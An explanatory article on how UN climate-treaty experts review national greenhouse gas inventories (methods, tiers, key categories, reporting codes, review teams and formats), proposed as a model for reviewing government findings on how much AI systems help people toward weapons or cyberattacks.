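# UNFCCC expert review of national greenhouse gas inventories as a model for reviewing national AI uplift findings

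## National emissions inventories, the climate treaties and AI uplift findings

In expert review of national greenhouse gas inventories, international teams of specialists check the emissions figures that governments submit under the UN climate treaties. They check whether each government applied the agreed methods properly, but take no measurements of their own. Annual review of industrialised countries' inventories has been mandatory since 2003, according to *Review Process*, a web page of the secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which organises the reviews. The procedure could also be a model for checking AI uplift findings, a newer kind of official statement in which a government reports how much AI systems help people to build weapons or mount cyberattacks.

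### What a national inventory is

A national inventory is a country's own estimate of the greenhouse gases that human activity on its territory adds to the atmosphere and removes from it, for instance by planting forests. It breaks the total down by gas, year and source, so a reader can look up, for example, the methane from cattle in 1997. According to the UNFCCC (2023) training course for reviewers, a well-made inventory includes enough documentation for someone else to reconstruct each calculation. A submission therefore has two parts: a set of standard tables, with the same categories for every country, and a long document that explains the methods, assumptions and data sources.

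Each government compiles its own inventory. It makes an inventory agency responsible for the work, and the agency draws on other public bodies and on national statistics collected mostly for other purposes, such as records of fuel use or livestock numbers. No instrument measures a country's total emissions, so for most sources the compilers multiply the amount of an activity by a figure for emissions per unit of that activity. They follow common rules that run to several volumes.

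Other countries have an interest in the result because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. A country that cuts its emissions pays for the cuts itself but shares the benefit with everyone, so its government will want to know whether other countries are cutting too. The main evidence is the figures those countries report about themselves. An inventory can be wrong because of bad faith or by mistake, for example when a statistics office loses track of how much lignite a power company burned.

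### What the three treaties required

The Convention, which governments agreed in 1992, obliges every Party (a state, or the European Union, that has joined) to develop, update and publish a national inventory using comparable methods. It also required developed countries to adopt policies to limit emissions and to report on them in detail, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels (United Nations, 1992). A poor inventory could embarrass a government before the Conference of the Parties, the assembly of member governments that runs the treaty, but it could not put the country over a binding limit, because the Convention set none.

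These developed countries are called Annex I Parties because they are listed in Annex I, at the end of the treaty. They are the industrialised countries that belonged to the OECD, a group of rich market economies, in 1992, plus Russia, the Baltic states and other countries then moving from central planning to markets (UNFCCC, *Parties & Observers*). Greece, which temporarily lost its right to trade carbon units in 2008, is on the list (United Nations, 1992). The other Parties are mostly developing countries. Until the Paris Agreement, they reported inventories less often and in less detail than Annex I Parties, which had to submit one every year.

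The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997 and in force from 2005, made the inventory a basis for legal compliance. It set binding targets for 37 industrialised and transition countries and the European Union, averaging a cut of 5 per cent from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012, according to UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol*. Those countries had to submit annual inventories and keep exact records of the emission units they held and traded. A country's compliance with its limit and its access to the carbon market both depended on these figures. A second round of targets covered 2013 to 2020. The system has since wound down. National registries lost the ability to transfer units to one another on 9 September 2023, and UNFCCC's *Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol* gives 31 March 2026 as the closing date for the central transaction log.

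The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended regular inventory reporting to all Parties and removed most of the legal consequences of the results. Every Party now submits an inventory with its biennial transparency report, which covers emissions, climate action and support. Developed countries must also submit one in the years between, and developing countries that lack capacity may use specified relaxations of the rules. Each country chooses its own target and uses the inventory to track progress towards it. The rules that UNFCCC teaches to reviewers require review to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". The inventories now matter mostly for trust among the Parties, and C2ES (2025), a US climate policy organisation, calls the reporting framework a critical lever for mutual confidence.

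### Assigned amounts and trading under Kyoto

Kyoto is the treaty under which an error in an inventory could be worth money. Each country with a target received an allowance for the whole period, called its assigned amount. The size of the allowance depended on the country's emissions in a base year, usually 1990, and on its target, which was a percentage of those emissions. The allowance came in units of one tonne of CO2 equivalent, the common measure into which compilers convert the different gases according to their warming effect.

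A hypothetical country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted a target of 95 per cent of that level would have an assigned amount of 100 million × 0.95 × 5, or 475 million units, for the five years from 2008 to 2012. At the end of the period it would have to hand in one unit for every tonne in its inventories for those years. If the inventories showed 460 million tonnes, it could sell its 15 million spare units to a country that was over its target, which is the basic transaction described in UNFCCC's *International Emissions Trading*. If they showed 490 million, it would have to buy 15 million units.

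UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amounts* (2017) points out that this kind of trading moves units between countries without changing the total number of units. Total emissions can still rise, though, if an inventory is wrong. Suppose the country emitted 475 million tonnes, but its inventories showed 460 million because of a faulty method. If it sells 15 million units and the buyer uses them to emit 15 million more tonnes than it otherwise could, the two countries exceed their joint limit by 15 million tonnes, even though both sets of accounts balance.

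An error in the base year works in the opposite direction. If the estimate for 1990 is 1 per cent too high, the country receives 4.75 million units that correspond to no real reduction. A government interested in trading units would therefore gain from a high figure for 1990 and low figures for 2008 onwards. The negotiators dealt with this partly by allowing a country to trade only while it met a list of requirements on method and reporting. The manual describes these requirements as a way to help ensure that a country reports its emissions accurately. The ordinary reporting, review and compliance procedures determined whether a country met them.

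### Review and verification

Review checks whether a government's report on itself follows the agreed method, while verification checks whether the reported figure matches independent measurement. Inventory review does only the first. The discussion paper *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* states that the process validates submissions against agreed requirements and does not compare them with independent measurements.

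Methane from landfill sites shows the difference between review and verification. A reviewer checks whether the country chose a permitted method for a source of that size, where it got its figures for buried waste, whether any years or sites are missing, and whether the explanation is clear enough to follow. Someone verifying the estimate might instead measure methane in the air downwind of the sites and calculate how much is escaping. An inventory can pass review and fail verification, because the permitted method may describe that country's landfills badly. Reviewers will also criticise a figure that is close to the truth if they can't tell how the compilers arrived at it.

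Official usage slightly blurs the distinction between review and verification. The secretariat's account of Kyoto refers to a "monitoring, review and verification system", but the verification it describes is an accounting check that trades in units followed the rules. UNFCCC's training course uses the word more strictly, for methods that are external to the inventory and apply independent data. These methods include comparison with another body's estimates, so the term covers more than physical measurement. Verification in this stricter sense is one of the quality checks around a country's own inventory, not the test that the international review team applies. Review also draws on some outside evidence. Under UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the technical review of information reported under the Convention*, the secretariat compares reported activity data, such as the quantity of fuel burned, with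 data from other authoritative sources. This checks the inputs to the estimate but does not establish whether the resulting emissions figure is right.

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on emissions, but the check on whether countries met them did not involve measuring the atmosphere. National totals generally carry an uncertainty of 3 to 8 per cent, according to *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, which is about the size of the average cut that Kyoto required. Compliance was judged as either met or not met, without regard to this uncertainty.

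The arrangement is less fragile than it looks from those numbers, because a constant error largely cancels in a comparison with the base year. If a country's figure for the carbon in its coal is 4 per cent too high in both 1990 and 2010, the percentage change in its coal emissions still comes out right. An error in only one of those years does not cancel, but a reviewer with the documents is well placed to spot a switch of method or data source partway through the series, which can cause such an error. Review can therefore protect a measure of change fairly well even when nobody knows the true level, but it gives much less protection when the level itself is what matters.

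Review is also less demanding for governments than inspection would be. Under the guidelines for Annex I inventories, expert teams are to conduct the examination in a facilitative and non-confrontational way and refrain from any political judgement. The country under review should answer questions and give the teams access to its data, and it can have confidential material protected.

### Uplift and national AI uplift findings

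Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with the other resources they would have had. As a harmless example, suppose a government institute recruits 200 adults who have never repaired a bicycle and asks each to replace a broken spoke and straighten the wheel. Half can use repair manuals and the web, and the other half can also use an AI system. If 40 people in the first group succeed and 55 in the second, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

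A national AI uplift finding is a government's stated conclusion about how much uplift one or more AI systems give, with the evidence for it. In the bicycle case, the government would state that the named system raises beginners' success rate by about 15 points, and would describe the test and its results. Findings that matter for security concern steps towards a weapon or a cyberattack, and testers have several ways of measuring uplift on those steps.

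Under this definition, uplift depends heavily on the "other resources they would have had". If the first group had worked without manuals or the web, perhaps only 10 of them would have managed the repair, and the same AI system would appear to give an uplift of 45 points. The comparison is a choice of method, much like the choice of an emission factor, and a reader who sees only the headline number cannot tell which comparison the testers chose.

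National AI uplift findings resemble emissions inventories in two ways. First, a government reports on itself, or on an industry under its authority, and may have a stake in the result. A country that hopes to sell its AI systems abroad would probably welcome a low uplift figure, while one that wants to justify tight controls might prefer a high one. Second, outsiders cannot easily repeat the work. They would need the country's fuel and farm records to redo an inventory. Repeating an uplift test would require the same version of the system, new participants and a full account of the tasks, which a government would be very reluctant to share if the test concerned weapons. If outsiders cannot repeat the work, checking how the government did it becomes an attractive alternative.

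There are reasons for caution in applying the inventory model to AI. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) judged in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that AI's impacts are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in geopolitical tension and national strategic interests. This kind of review also needs an agreed method to check against. The sentence of the 1992 climate treaty that obliged Parties to report also committed them to comparable methods.

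No international body appears to review national AI uplift findings at present. The two closest international efforts serve a different purpose. The first is the International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up by a resolution of August 2025 to assess AI's risks, opportunities and impacts every year. It analyses existing research and does not conduct its own. In *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, published in The Global Observatory, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University discussed an arrangement in which national AI bodies would assess risk at home and report to the panel, much as governments already report self-assessments of nuclear risk to the International Atomic Energy Agency. She offered it as something the panel might grow into, and warned that the quality of national assessments could vary greatly.

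The second effort is the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the British government commissioned in 2023 with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Pouget and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the report relied only on published sources and had no mechanism for taking in classified or proprietary data. Its writers could cite an uplift finding that a government had chosen to publish, but they had no standing to ask how the government ran the test.

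Proposals to copy climate institutions for AI usually take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model. Pouget and colleagues, for example, recommend something like it for the UN's work on AI. The IPCC assesses published research and writes the manual of methods for emissions inventories, but the expert review teams check whether countries have applied the manual correctly. An IPCC for AI would therefore not review national AI uplift findings.

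## The common rules for estimating and reporting emissions

Expert review teams check inventories against the *2006 IPCC Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*. The guidelines contain formulas for estimating emissions, but governments also had to agree on how much effort to put into each source, what to do when data are missing, how to lay out the tables and which records to keep.

### Activity data and emission factors

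The basic formula for most sources is:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

For peat soil under crops, the activity data are the hectares farmed, and the emission factor is the carbon that each hectare loses to the air in a year. The training course for reviewers, UNFCCC's *BTR Review Training* (2023), quotes the IPCC's standard factors: 5 tonnes of carbon per hectare per year in cool temperate zones, 10 in warm temperate zones and 20 in the tropics. A hypothetical warm temperate country with 30,000 hectares of such land would calculate:

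30,000 hectares × 10 tonnes = 300,000 tonnes of carbon

300,000 × 44/12 = 1.1 million tonnes of CO2

The second step converts carbon to carbon dioxide, which weighs 44/12 times as much as the carbon in it. If the compilers had used the cool temperate factor, they would have reported half the emissions. A reviewer could catch that mistake with only a climate map, and one of the course's exercises describes a country that makes it.

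The formula does not suit every source. Landfill waste gives off methane for decades, so this year's emissions depend on what people buried long ago, and the Guidelines use a different method for landfills.

### The three tiers of method

For most sources the Guidelines offer three methods of increasing difficulty, called tiers. To estimate the methane that cattle belch, for example, compilers using tier 1 multiply the number of cattle by a default factor printed in the Guidelines. Under tier 2 they calculate their own factor from the weight and feed of the country's animals. Tier 3 covers the most demanding methods, such as detailed models.

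The tiers let countries with small inventory teams take part. According to a brochure from the IPCC, compilers with considerable resources can use sophisticated methods while those with fewer "can still use comparable good practice methods". Tier 1 therefore has to work with statistics that any country can obtain, but its default factors may fit a particular country badly. Under the reporting guidelines for Annex I Parties, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its nineteenth session* (2014), developed countries should therefore use their own factors where they have them, provided that these are more accurate than the defaults and that the country explains them.

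Higher tiers are usually more accurate but harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can redo a tier 1 estimate with a calculator. A country that uses a tier 3 model has to describe the model's main equations, assumptions, inputs and calibration, and supply verification information, but a reviewer probably still has to take part of the model on trust.

The Guidelines limit a country's choice of tier. For each source, they provide a decision tree, a flow chart that leads to a recommended method. *Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories* (Goodwin, Paciornik and colleagues, 2019), a chapter of the 2019 Refinement, the IPCC's update to the manual, gives the general version. Compilers first ask whether the source is a key category, meaning one that matters to the national total or its trend. For a key category, they normally use tier 2 or 3 and collect the necessary data unless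 doing so would seriously drain resources from other key categories. A country that uses tier 1 for a key category instead must document why. For other sources, compilers can use any method that suits the available data. Reviewers can go through the same tree to check whether the compilers followed it correctly.

### How compilers pick the key categories

The standard test for key categories can be done in a spreadsheet. Compilers list the emissions or removals from every category, counting removals as positive numbers so that they don't cancel emissions. They divide each figure by the sum of the list, sort the shares from largest to smallest, and mark categories as key until the running total reaches 95 per cent.

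Goodwin and colleagues list the categories in Finland's inventory for 2016 by size. Existing forests come first, with 35.8 million tonnes of CO2 removed from the air, or 32 per cent of the list's total. Coal and other solid fuels in the energy industries follow with 9.0 million tonnes, then road diesel with 7.8 million, which brings the running total to 47 per cent. The running total passes 95 per cent at the thirty-first category, domestic shipping, with 0.4 million tonnes.

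A parallel test ranks categories by how much their emissions have changed since the base year. It identifies sources that have become small, such as Finland's nitric acid plants, whose nitrous oxide emissions fell from 1.6 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 1990 to 0.2 million in 2016. A category that accounts for much of a country's reported cut deserves scrutiny even if its remaining emissions are small.

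The IPCC based the 95 per cent threshold on an evaluation of several inventories, which suggested that categories above it would cover about 90 per cent of the total uncertainty. The test has a weakness, though, because compilers decide how finely to divide the categories. If they split one large source into ten small ones, some may fall below the threshold and be exempt from the stricter methods. Goodwin and colleagues advise against dividing sources that share a method and factor, and countries have to report the level of detail they used, so reviewers can at least see how the categories were divided.

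### Uncertainty and recalculation

For each category, countries must report a single figure, not a range, but they also estimate how far off it might be. When two numbers are multiplied, the simplest IPCC method combines their percentage uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the hypothetical country knows its area of farmed peat to within 10 per cent and its emission factor to within 90 per cent, the uncertainty of the result is √(10² + 90²), or about 91 per cent. Better research on the emission factor would reduce this uncertainty much more than a better land survey, which could lower it to 90 per cent at best.

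The main use of the uncertainty estimates is to set priorities in this way. They are a poor basis for comparing countries because compilers often have to rely on expert judgement, which UNFCCC's course calls "inherently subjective". The course warns reviewers not to assume that one country's uncertainty analysis is comparable with another's.

Countries recalculate earlier years so that a change in data or method doesn't look like a change in emissions. Suppose that new field research in 2015 gives the country a factor of 8 tonnes in place of 10. If its compilers used the new factor only from 2015 onwards, reported emissions would drop from 1.1 million to 0.88 million tonnes although nothing had changed in the fields. The rules therefore require them to recalculate the series back to the base year, explain why and show the effect on the trend. A country's figure for 1990 can therefore still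 change decades later. If the older data do not exist, compilers can fill the gap with approved techniques, such as interpolating between known years or estimating from a related statistic.

### The five quality criteria

Reviewers sort the problems they find under five criteria. The definitions below follow the UNFCCC guidelines for Annex I Parties, and the examples come from the reviewers' course.

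| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Clear explanation of data sources, assumptions and methods, so that others can replicate and assess the inventory | No source given for the amount of solid fuel that cement plants burned |
| Accuracy | No systematic over- or underestimate as far as anyone can judge, and as little uncertainty as practicable | A cool-climate factor for soils in a mostly warm country |
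| Consistency | The same methods and consistent data for all years, or a transparent recalculation | Tier 1 for lead production up to 2000 and tier 2 afterwards |
| Comparability | Agreed methods and formats, with each source in its agreed place | Process emissions from steelmaking reported under energy |
| Completeness | All sources, sinks and gases that have an agreed method, across the whole territory | No estimate of nitrous oxide from pig manure in 2015 |

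Accuracy is harder to judge than the other four. A reviewer can assess transparency, consistency and comparability almost entirely from documents, and can check much of completeness against outside statistics. But accuracy refers to true emissions, which nobody in the process knows. The official definition includes the qualifier "as far as can be judged", so a reviewer can apply it by checking whether the method or data contain a recognisable bias.

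### Reporting tables and codes for gaps

Under the Paris Agreement, compilers complete a set of 49 standard tables for each year. An inventory submitted in 2024 with data for 1990 to 2022 therefore contains 33 sets. Compilers enter the detailed figures, and the software adds them up into totals for each sector and for the country.

Every open cell must contain either a number or a code. Compilers may not leave it blank, and may not enter zero, because a reader could mistake that for a very small number after rounding. There are six codes:

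| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NO (not occurring) | The activity does not take place in the country |
| NE (not estimated) | The activity may take place, but the country has not estimated its emissions |
| NA (not applicable) | The activity takes place but does not emit this gas |
| IE (included elsewhere) | The emissions appear under another category |
| C (confidential) | Publishing the figure would reveal confidential information |
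| FX (flexibility) | A developing country is using one of the relaxations open to it |

An example from the course shows why the difference between NO and NE matters. A country enters NO for certain organic fertilisers. When the reviewers ask, it agrees that its farmers do spread compost and that it lacks the data to estimate the emissions. The reviewers recommend changing the code to NE. The national total stays the same, but readers can now see that the country has a source of emissions it has not estimated.

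Countries that enter NE ("not estimated") for a category must explain why, and the rules limit how much they can leave out because it is too small. For developed countries, each category omitted for this reason must be below 0.05 per cent of national emissions and no more than 500,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, and all of them together must stay below 0.1 per cent. A country that emits 100 million tonnes could therefore omit less than 50,000 tonnes in any one category and less than 100,000 in total. Compilers still need a rough estimate to show that a source is below the limit. Once a developed country has reported a source, it has to keep reporting it.

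### Implied emission factors

Since the tables contain both emissions and activity data, the software can divide emissions by activity to get the implied emission factor. This factor often reveals errors that are hard to see in the emissions figures alone.

Suppose a country reports 4.75 million tonnes of CO2 from 50,000 terajoules of coal in one year, and 4.40 million tonnes from 55,000 terajoules in the next. Dividing emissions by fuel gives implied factors of 95 and 80 tonnes per terajoule. The IPCC's default factors for the main types of coal lie between about 95 and 101, so a change in the coal itself can't explain the fall to 80. The emissions totals alone would show only a modest decline. Someone may have mistyped a number, or the compilers may have moved some of the emissions to another category without moving the fuel. The reviewer can't yet tell which, but can ask the country about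 it. Comparing a country's factor with those of other countries can reveal problems in the same way.

Checking the ratio of emissions to activity data cannot reveal an error that changes both by the same proportion. If the statistics office overlooks a tenth of the coal, both come out a tenth too low and the ratio remains normal. The IPCC Guidelines have a separate check for fuels, the reference approach, which estimates CO2 from the national fuel supply (roughly production plus imports, minus exports and additions to stocks) instead of from what each sector reports burning. UNFCCC's guidelines say developed countries should publish a comparison of the two estimates. An emission factor that is wrong but constant and within the normal range could pass both checks.

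### What a national system must do

The rules also cover the organisation that produces the numbers. Under the Kyoto Protocol, decision 19/CMP.1 of November 2005 set out the duties of a national system, the institutions and procedures behind an inventory. According to UNFCCC's *Guidelines for national systems*, each Annex I Party must:

- designate a single national entity with overall responsibility for the inventory
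- allocate specific responsibilities for choosing methods, collecting data, processing, archiving and quality checks
- ensure that it has enough capacity, including technically competent staff, to finish on time
- write a quality plan and carry out the general checks in it
- identify key categories, use suitable methods for them and collect enough data to support those methods
- estimate uncertainty for each category and for the total, and do any recalculations by the agreed rules
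- have a process for officially approving the inventory before submission
- archive the factors, the activity data and the records of how it produced them, together with records of its quality checks and reviews
- give review teams access to the archive and answer their questions promptly.

Some items are only recommendations. A country *should* have its inventory reviewed before submission by people who did not work on it, and *should* keep the archive in one place.

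The archive probably matters most to an outside reviewer. Without it, a reviewer can't trace a published total back to the original data, and after a few staff changes the country may not be able to either. Reviewers can also assess whether a country meets these duties without knowing its true emissions. Greece, for example, lost its trading rights in 2008 because of problems with its national system, not the size of its emissions.

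These guidelines continued to apply in Kyoto's second period, with changes listed in a compilation of decisions by UNFCCC (2017). Developed countries' reporting guidelines under the Convention contain a very similar list, but use "should" rather than "shall" for most items. The Paris rules also use "should" for setting up such arrangements.

### Who writes the methods and who adopts them

Specialists write the methods. The key category chapter, for example, was written by specialists from the UK, Brazil and the United States, with a contributor from Finland. Governments then comment on the drafts and accept the result at a session of the IPCC. The record of the 2006 session (IPCC, 2018) describes a contact group set up to settle how to treat emissions from land that people flood, for instance behind a dam. One question was whether certain methods belonged in the main text or in an appendix,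 as a basis for future development. The choice affected which emissions countries would have to count.

The Parties to each climate treaty decide separately whether countries must use a method the IPCC has accepted, and this can take years. The IPCC accepted the current Guidelines in 2006. The Conference of the Parties adopted rules based on them in November 2013, and developed countries first had to apply those rules in the inventories due in April 2015, nine years after the IPCC's acceptance. Until then, inventories under the Kyoto Protocol followed a manual from 1996 and additional guidance from 2000.

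The 2019 Refinement adds methods for new technologies and for sources that the 2006 volumes covered poorly, and updates many default factors. When the UNFCCC published its course in 2023, use of the Refinement was still voluntary. Reviewers could check a country's inventory against it if the country had chosen to use it, but could not even encourage other countries to adopt it. The IPCC fixes small errors faster, and its website lists corrections to the energy volume from April 2007 to July 2023 (IPCC 2006).

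Slow revision helps emissions reporting because a stable method keeps estimates comparable over many years, and coal still burns the way it did in 2006. The same pace would suit AI uplift badly because there is no agreed method yet, and one that took nine years to come into force would be written for systems no longer in use.

### Where the rules remain loose

The agreed methods work best for fuels, because companies weigh and pay for what they burn and nearly all of the carbon in it ends up as CO2. Forests and soils are much harder. The net figure for a forest is the difference between large flows in and out, which compilers estimate from sample plots and models. The Guidelines count what happens on "managed land" as caused by humans, but each country decides which of its land is managed. The IPCC's *Introduction* (2006) to the volume on agriculture and land also gives separate definitions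 of the tiers for land use.

For Finland, Goodwin and colleagues give an uncertainty of 2 per cent for solid fuels in manufacturing and construction, 30 per cent for existing forest, 151 per cent for existing cropland and 153 per cent for wetlands. They also run a second version of the key category test, which multiplies the size of each category by its uncertainty. This cuts the list from 31 categories to 16. Coal, diesel and every other fuel drop out, and only land use, agriculture and waste remain.

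Negotiators have partly isolated this problem from the rest of the inventory. Countries identify their key categories both with and without land use, and the limits for omitting small sources are based on a national total that excludes it. The forest figure still needs a review, but the review can't establish it precisely. Even if Finland's compilers followed every rule, its forests could plausibly have removed anywhere from about 25 to 46 million tonnes of CO2 in 2016, a range more than twice the size of the country's emissions from solid fuels in the energy industries.

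## Choosing a review team and checking a report

In 2014 the Conference of the Parties adopted decision 13/CP.20, which contains the UNFCCC guidelines for reviewing developed countries' inventories. The secretariat picks a team of experts for each review and runs initial checks. The team then spends about a week on the inventory and writes a report. Most countries now go through a similar procedure under the Paris Agreement, but without some of the firmer rules.

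### Which rules still apply

Parties to the Paris Agreement had to switch to the agreement's own review rules at the end of 2024, when their first reports under it were due. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019) records this switch, which also covers inventories from years without a biennial transparency report. Decision 13/CP.20 still governs the review of any developed country that belongs to the Convention but not to the Paris Agreement. Reviewers also use parts of it for chapters on subjects such as climate research and public education in national communications, the broader reports that countries submit every four years.

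The Paris rules (UNFCCC decision 18/CMA.1) keep much of the older procedure, including the roster of experts, the two lead reviewers, the desk, centralised and in-country formats, the advance questions and the draft findings at the end of the review week. But their chapter on review does not repeat the older rules that bar experts from reviewing their own country, treat unanswered questions as a failure to follow the guidelines, and draw attention to a problem the country has ignored in three reviews.

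### Who can serve as a reviewer

Governments and intergovernmental organisations can nominate experts to a roster. Experts can also nominate themselves through an online form, but their government must approve the nomination. In September 2021 the roster listed 1,853 inventory experts, two-thirds of them from countries outside Annex I, according to the UNFCCC secretariat's yearly report, *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2021). Only 643 of the experts had passed all the examinations for reviewers.

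The secretariat runs the training, and its basic course in 2021 consisted of nine weeks of online study, webinars on each sector and a three-day simulated review. Forty-one people sat the final examinations that March, and 16 qualified. Experts can skip the course if they pass a similar assessment. The secretariat also offers an online course on complex models and higher-tier methods, but nobody took it in that reporting cycle.

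Qualified people are often unavailable. The secretariat invited 182 experts to the 2021 reviews, and 63 declined because of other commitments, heavy workloads, lack of money or other reasons. Reviewers from Japan, the UK, Australia and Brazil filled 35 of the 119 places, while 12 Annex I Parties, including Spain, Norway and Austria, supplied no reviewers.

Reviewers serve in a personal capacity, and decision 13/CP.20 bars nationals of the country under review and anyone that country has nominated or funded. Reviewers are less independent in other ways. The richer countries pay for the reviewers they nominate, and many reviewers have prepared inventories at home. Acosta, Pesmajoglou and colleagues explain in *Technical review of national greenhouse gas inventories* that the secretariat chose reviewers for the trial reviews of 2000 and 2001 mainly for their experience in preparing inventories.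 Such reviewers may therefore review a neighbour's inventory and have that neighbour's experts review theirs a year or two later. They know where compilers tend to go wrong, but they may be reluctant to write a harsh report.

### How a team divides the work

Six experts reviewed Greece's inventory in Athens from 23 to 28 April 2007. They worked under the Kyoto Protocol's review guidelines, which followed much the same steps as decision 13/CP.20. *Report of the review of the initial report of Greece* (UNFCCC, 2007) names the experts. *Introduction to the Initial Review Report of Greece* (Oinonen, 2008), a pair of slide presentations by one of the experts, lists their extra tasks.

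| Role | Reviewer | Extra task |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist, for matters that cut across sectors | Paul Filliger, Switzerland | National system |
| Energy | Matej Gasperič, Slovenia | None |
| Industrial processes | Teemu Oinonen, Finland | Assigned amount |
| Agriculture | Erda Lin, China | None |
| Land use and forestry | Héctor Ginzo, Argentina | Greece's definition of forest and choice of land activities to count |
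| Waste | Jose Ramon Villarin, Philippines | Registry of emission units |

Assigning one person to each sector makes the workload uneven. Energy accounted for 73.6 per cent of Greece's emissions in the base year, and Gasperič had to cover all of it, from power stations to domestic flights. All six adjustments the team later made to Greece's figures were in his sector. Teams that review several inventories at once are larger. For the centralised reviews of 2021, the secretariat invited two to four experts for each sector and two generalists.

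Every team has two lead reviewers, one from an Annex I Party and one from a country outside Annex I. In Athens they were Oinonen and Villarin. Lead reviewers coordinate the questions to the country, advise less experienced colleagues and make sure the team follows up on problems from earlier reports. They are also responsible for treating countries alike, although the whole team is responsible for the findings. The secretariat tries not to appoint land-use experts as lead reviewers, probably because reviewing their own sector takes so much time.

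The secretariat must first make sure that a team's members can cover all the sectors. It then looks for a balance between members from Annex I countries and members from other countries, and for at least one person who speaks the language of the country under review. The same team can't review a country twice in a row.

The secretariat also draws up the schedule, supplies the report template, keeps a record of exchanges with the country, and edits the final report with the lead reviewers. These tasks give it considerable influence over the review, even though the experts are formally responsible for the findings.

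### The secretariat's first check

Inventories arrive by 15 April, and most full reviews have taken place in the autumn. In between, the secretariat makes an initial assessment in two parts. The first is a status report, which records whether the submission arrived on time, whether any tables or years are missing and whether the country has used codes to explain the gaps. The secretariat sends the country a draft within three weeks of the submission date and later publishes the result. If a country submits tables without the document that explains them, the experts should not review the inventory.

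The second part is an assessment report, which goes only to the country and the review team. To prepare it, the secretariat compares the country's figures with those of other countries, with the country's earlier submissions and, where possible, with outside statistics. It looks for unusual implied emission factors, breaks in the series and disagreements between the tables and the text. The country gets the draft at least seven weeks before the review and has three weeks to comment.

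Software does much of this comparison. UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2025) describes the tests that the secretariat applied to 41 countries' inventories in 2025. Paris reports were not due that year, so these countries had only this automated check, which the Paris rules call a simplified review. It produced 7,712 findings, or about 188 per country.

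| What the secretariat looked for | Share of findings |
|---|---|
| A code such as NO or NE that had changed since the previous inventory | 42.1% |
| An unusually large change in emissions from one year to the next | 21.1% |
| A source marked "not estimated", or a missing gas or sector | 15.7% |
| A recalculation of more than 2 per cent in a category that is not negligible | 9.4% |
| An implied emission factor far from those of other developed countries | 5.2% |
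| A category that had newly become key | 5.0% |
| A gap of more than 5 per cent between the two ways of estimating fuel use or its CO2 | 1.5% |

To find unusual changes from year to year, the secretariat calculates a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and the average. Suppose a category's emissions normally grow by 1 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If they rise by 8 per cent one year, the z-score is (8 − 1)/2, or 3.5. The tool flags any z-score above 3. For implied emission factors, it flags any country more than two standard deviations from the median for developed countries.

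A finding of this kind is a reason to ask the country a question, and there may be an innocent explanation. The tool checks only the tables, so it can flag a change that the country has already explained in the accompanying document. Three countries complained of duplicated work, particularly over recalculations they had already explained. Comparison with other countries can also miss a mistake if most of them made it, because their factors would define the normal range.

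In a full review, the experts should receive all this material a month before they start. They send the country their first questions two weeks before the review week. A database holds the issues that reviewers have raised since 2015, so a new team can see what earlier teams asked and how the country replied.

### Desk, centralised and in-country reviews

Before 2000, a team reviewing a developed country's climate report usually had one inventory expert, who spent no more than a day on the inventory. Acosta and colleagues, who worked at the secretariat, write that this was not enough to judge the quality of the data. The secretariat then tested three review formats on 30 inventories, reviewing some countries in more than one format to compare the results. Decision 13/CP.20 kept all three formats.

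| | Desk review | Centralised review | In-country review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the experts work | In their own countries | Together in one place, such as Bonn | In the country under review |
| Inventories per team | Up to two | Up to four | One |
| Frequency for each country | At most once every three years | No set frequency | At least once every five years |
| Scope | Earlier recommendations, large recalculations and key categories | All the requirements on methods, data and reporting | The same, plus the paper trail and the institutions behind the inventory |

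Desk reviews are the cheapest to arrange, and only experienced reviewers may do them. They concentrate on what has changed. The team examines any recalculation that altered a category by more than 2 per cent or the national total by more than 0.5 per cent. An old error that has not led to a recalculation could easily be missed, unless it is in a key category.

In a centralised review, the experts examine the whole inventory and can discuss it in person, but they still depend on what the country sends them. Only a team that visits the country can meet the compilers, open their spreadsheets and ask to see the file behind a number. A visit needs the country's consent. A team that finds problems can recommend a visit for the following year if it gives its reasons and lists the questions to pursue. A country can also request a visit, perhaps because it wants help.

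The guidelines call for a review of every inventory every year, but the secretariat's regular budget has covered only one review per country every two years. Teams reviewed 24 of the 44 inventories submitted in 2019, according to an earlier edition of the secretariat's yearly report, UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (January 2021). Fifteen of these reviews were centralised, six were country visits and three were desk reviews. During the pandemic, experts did even the centralised reviews from home, and the lead reviewers noted that newcomers got less coaching as a result.

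Visits have become more common since reporting under the Paris Agreement began, because the new rules normally require one for a country's first report. In the first half of 2025 the secretariat completed 29 reviews under the Agreement, 25 of them in-country, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Technical reviews advance climate transparency, reporting capacity*.

### Following the paper trail to a cement plant

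An inventory's paper trail is the set of records that connects the original data to the published estimate. For one source, it might run from a company's production return to a statistical table, then to a spreadsheet that multiplies the figure by an emission factor, and then to the total in the national report. Reviewers on a visit follow some of these trails and look at how the country organises its quality checks and archives. They can't do this for every number in a week, so they need to choose their questions carefully.

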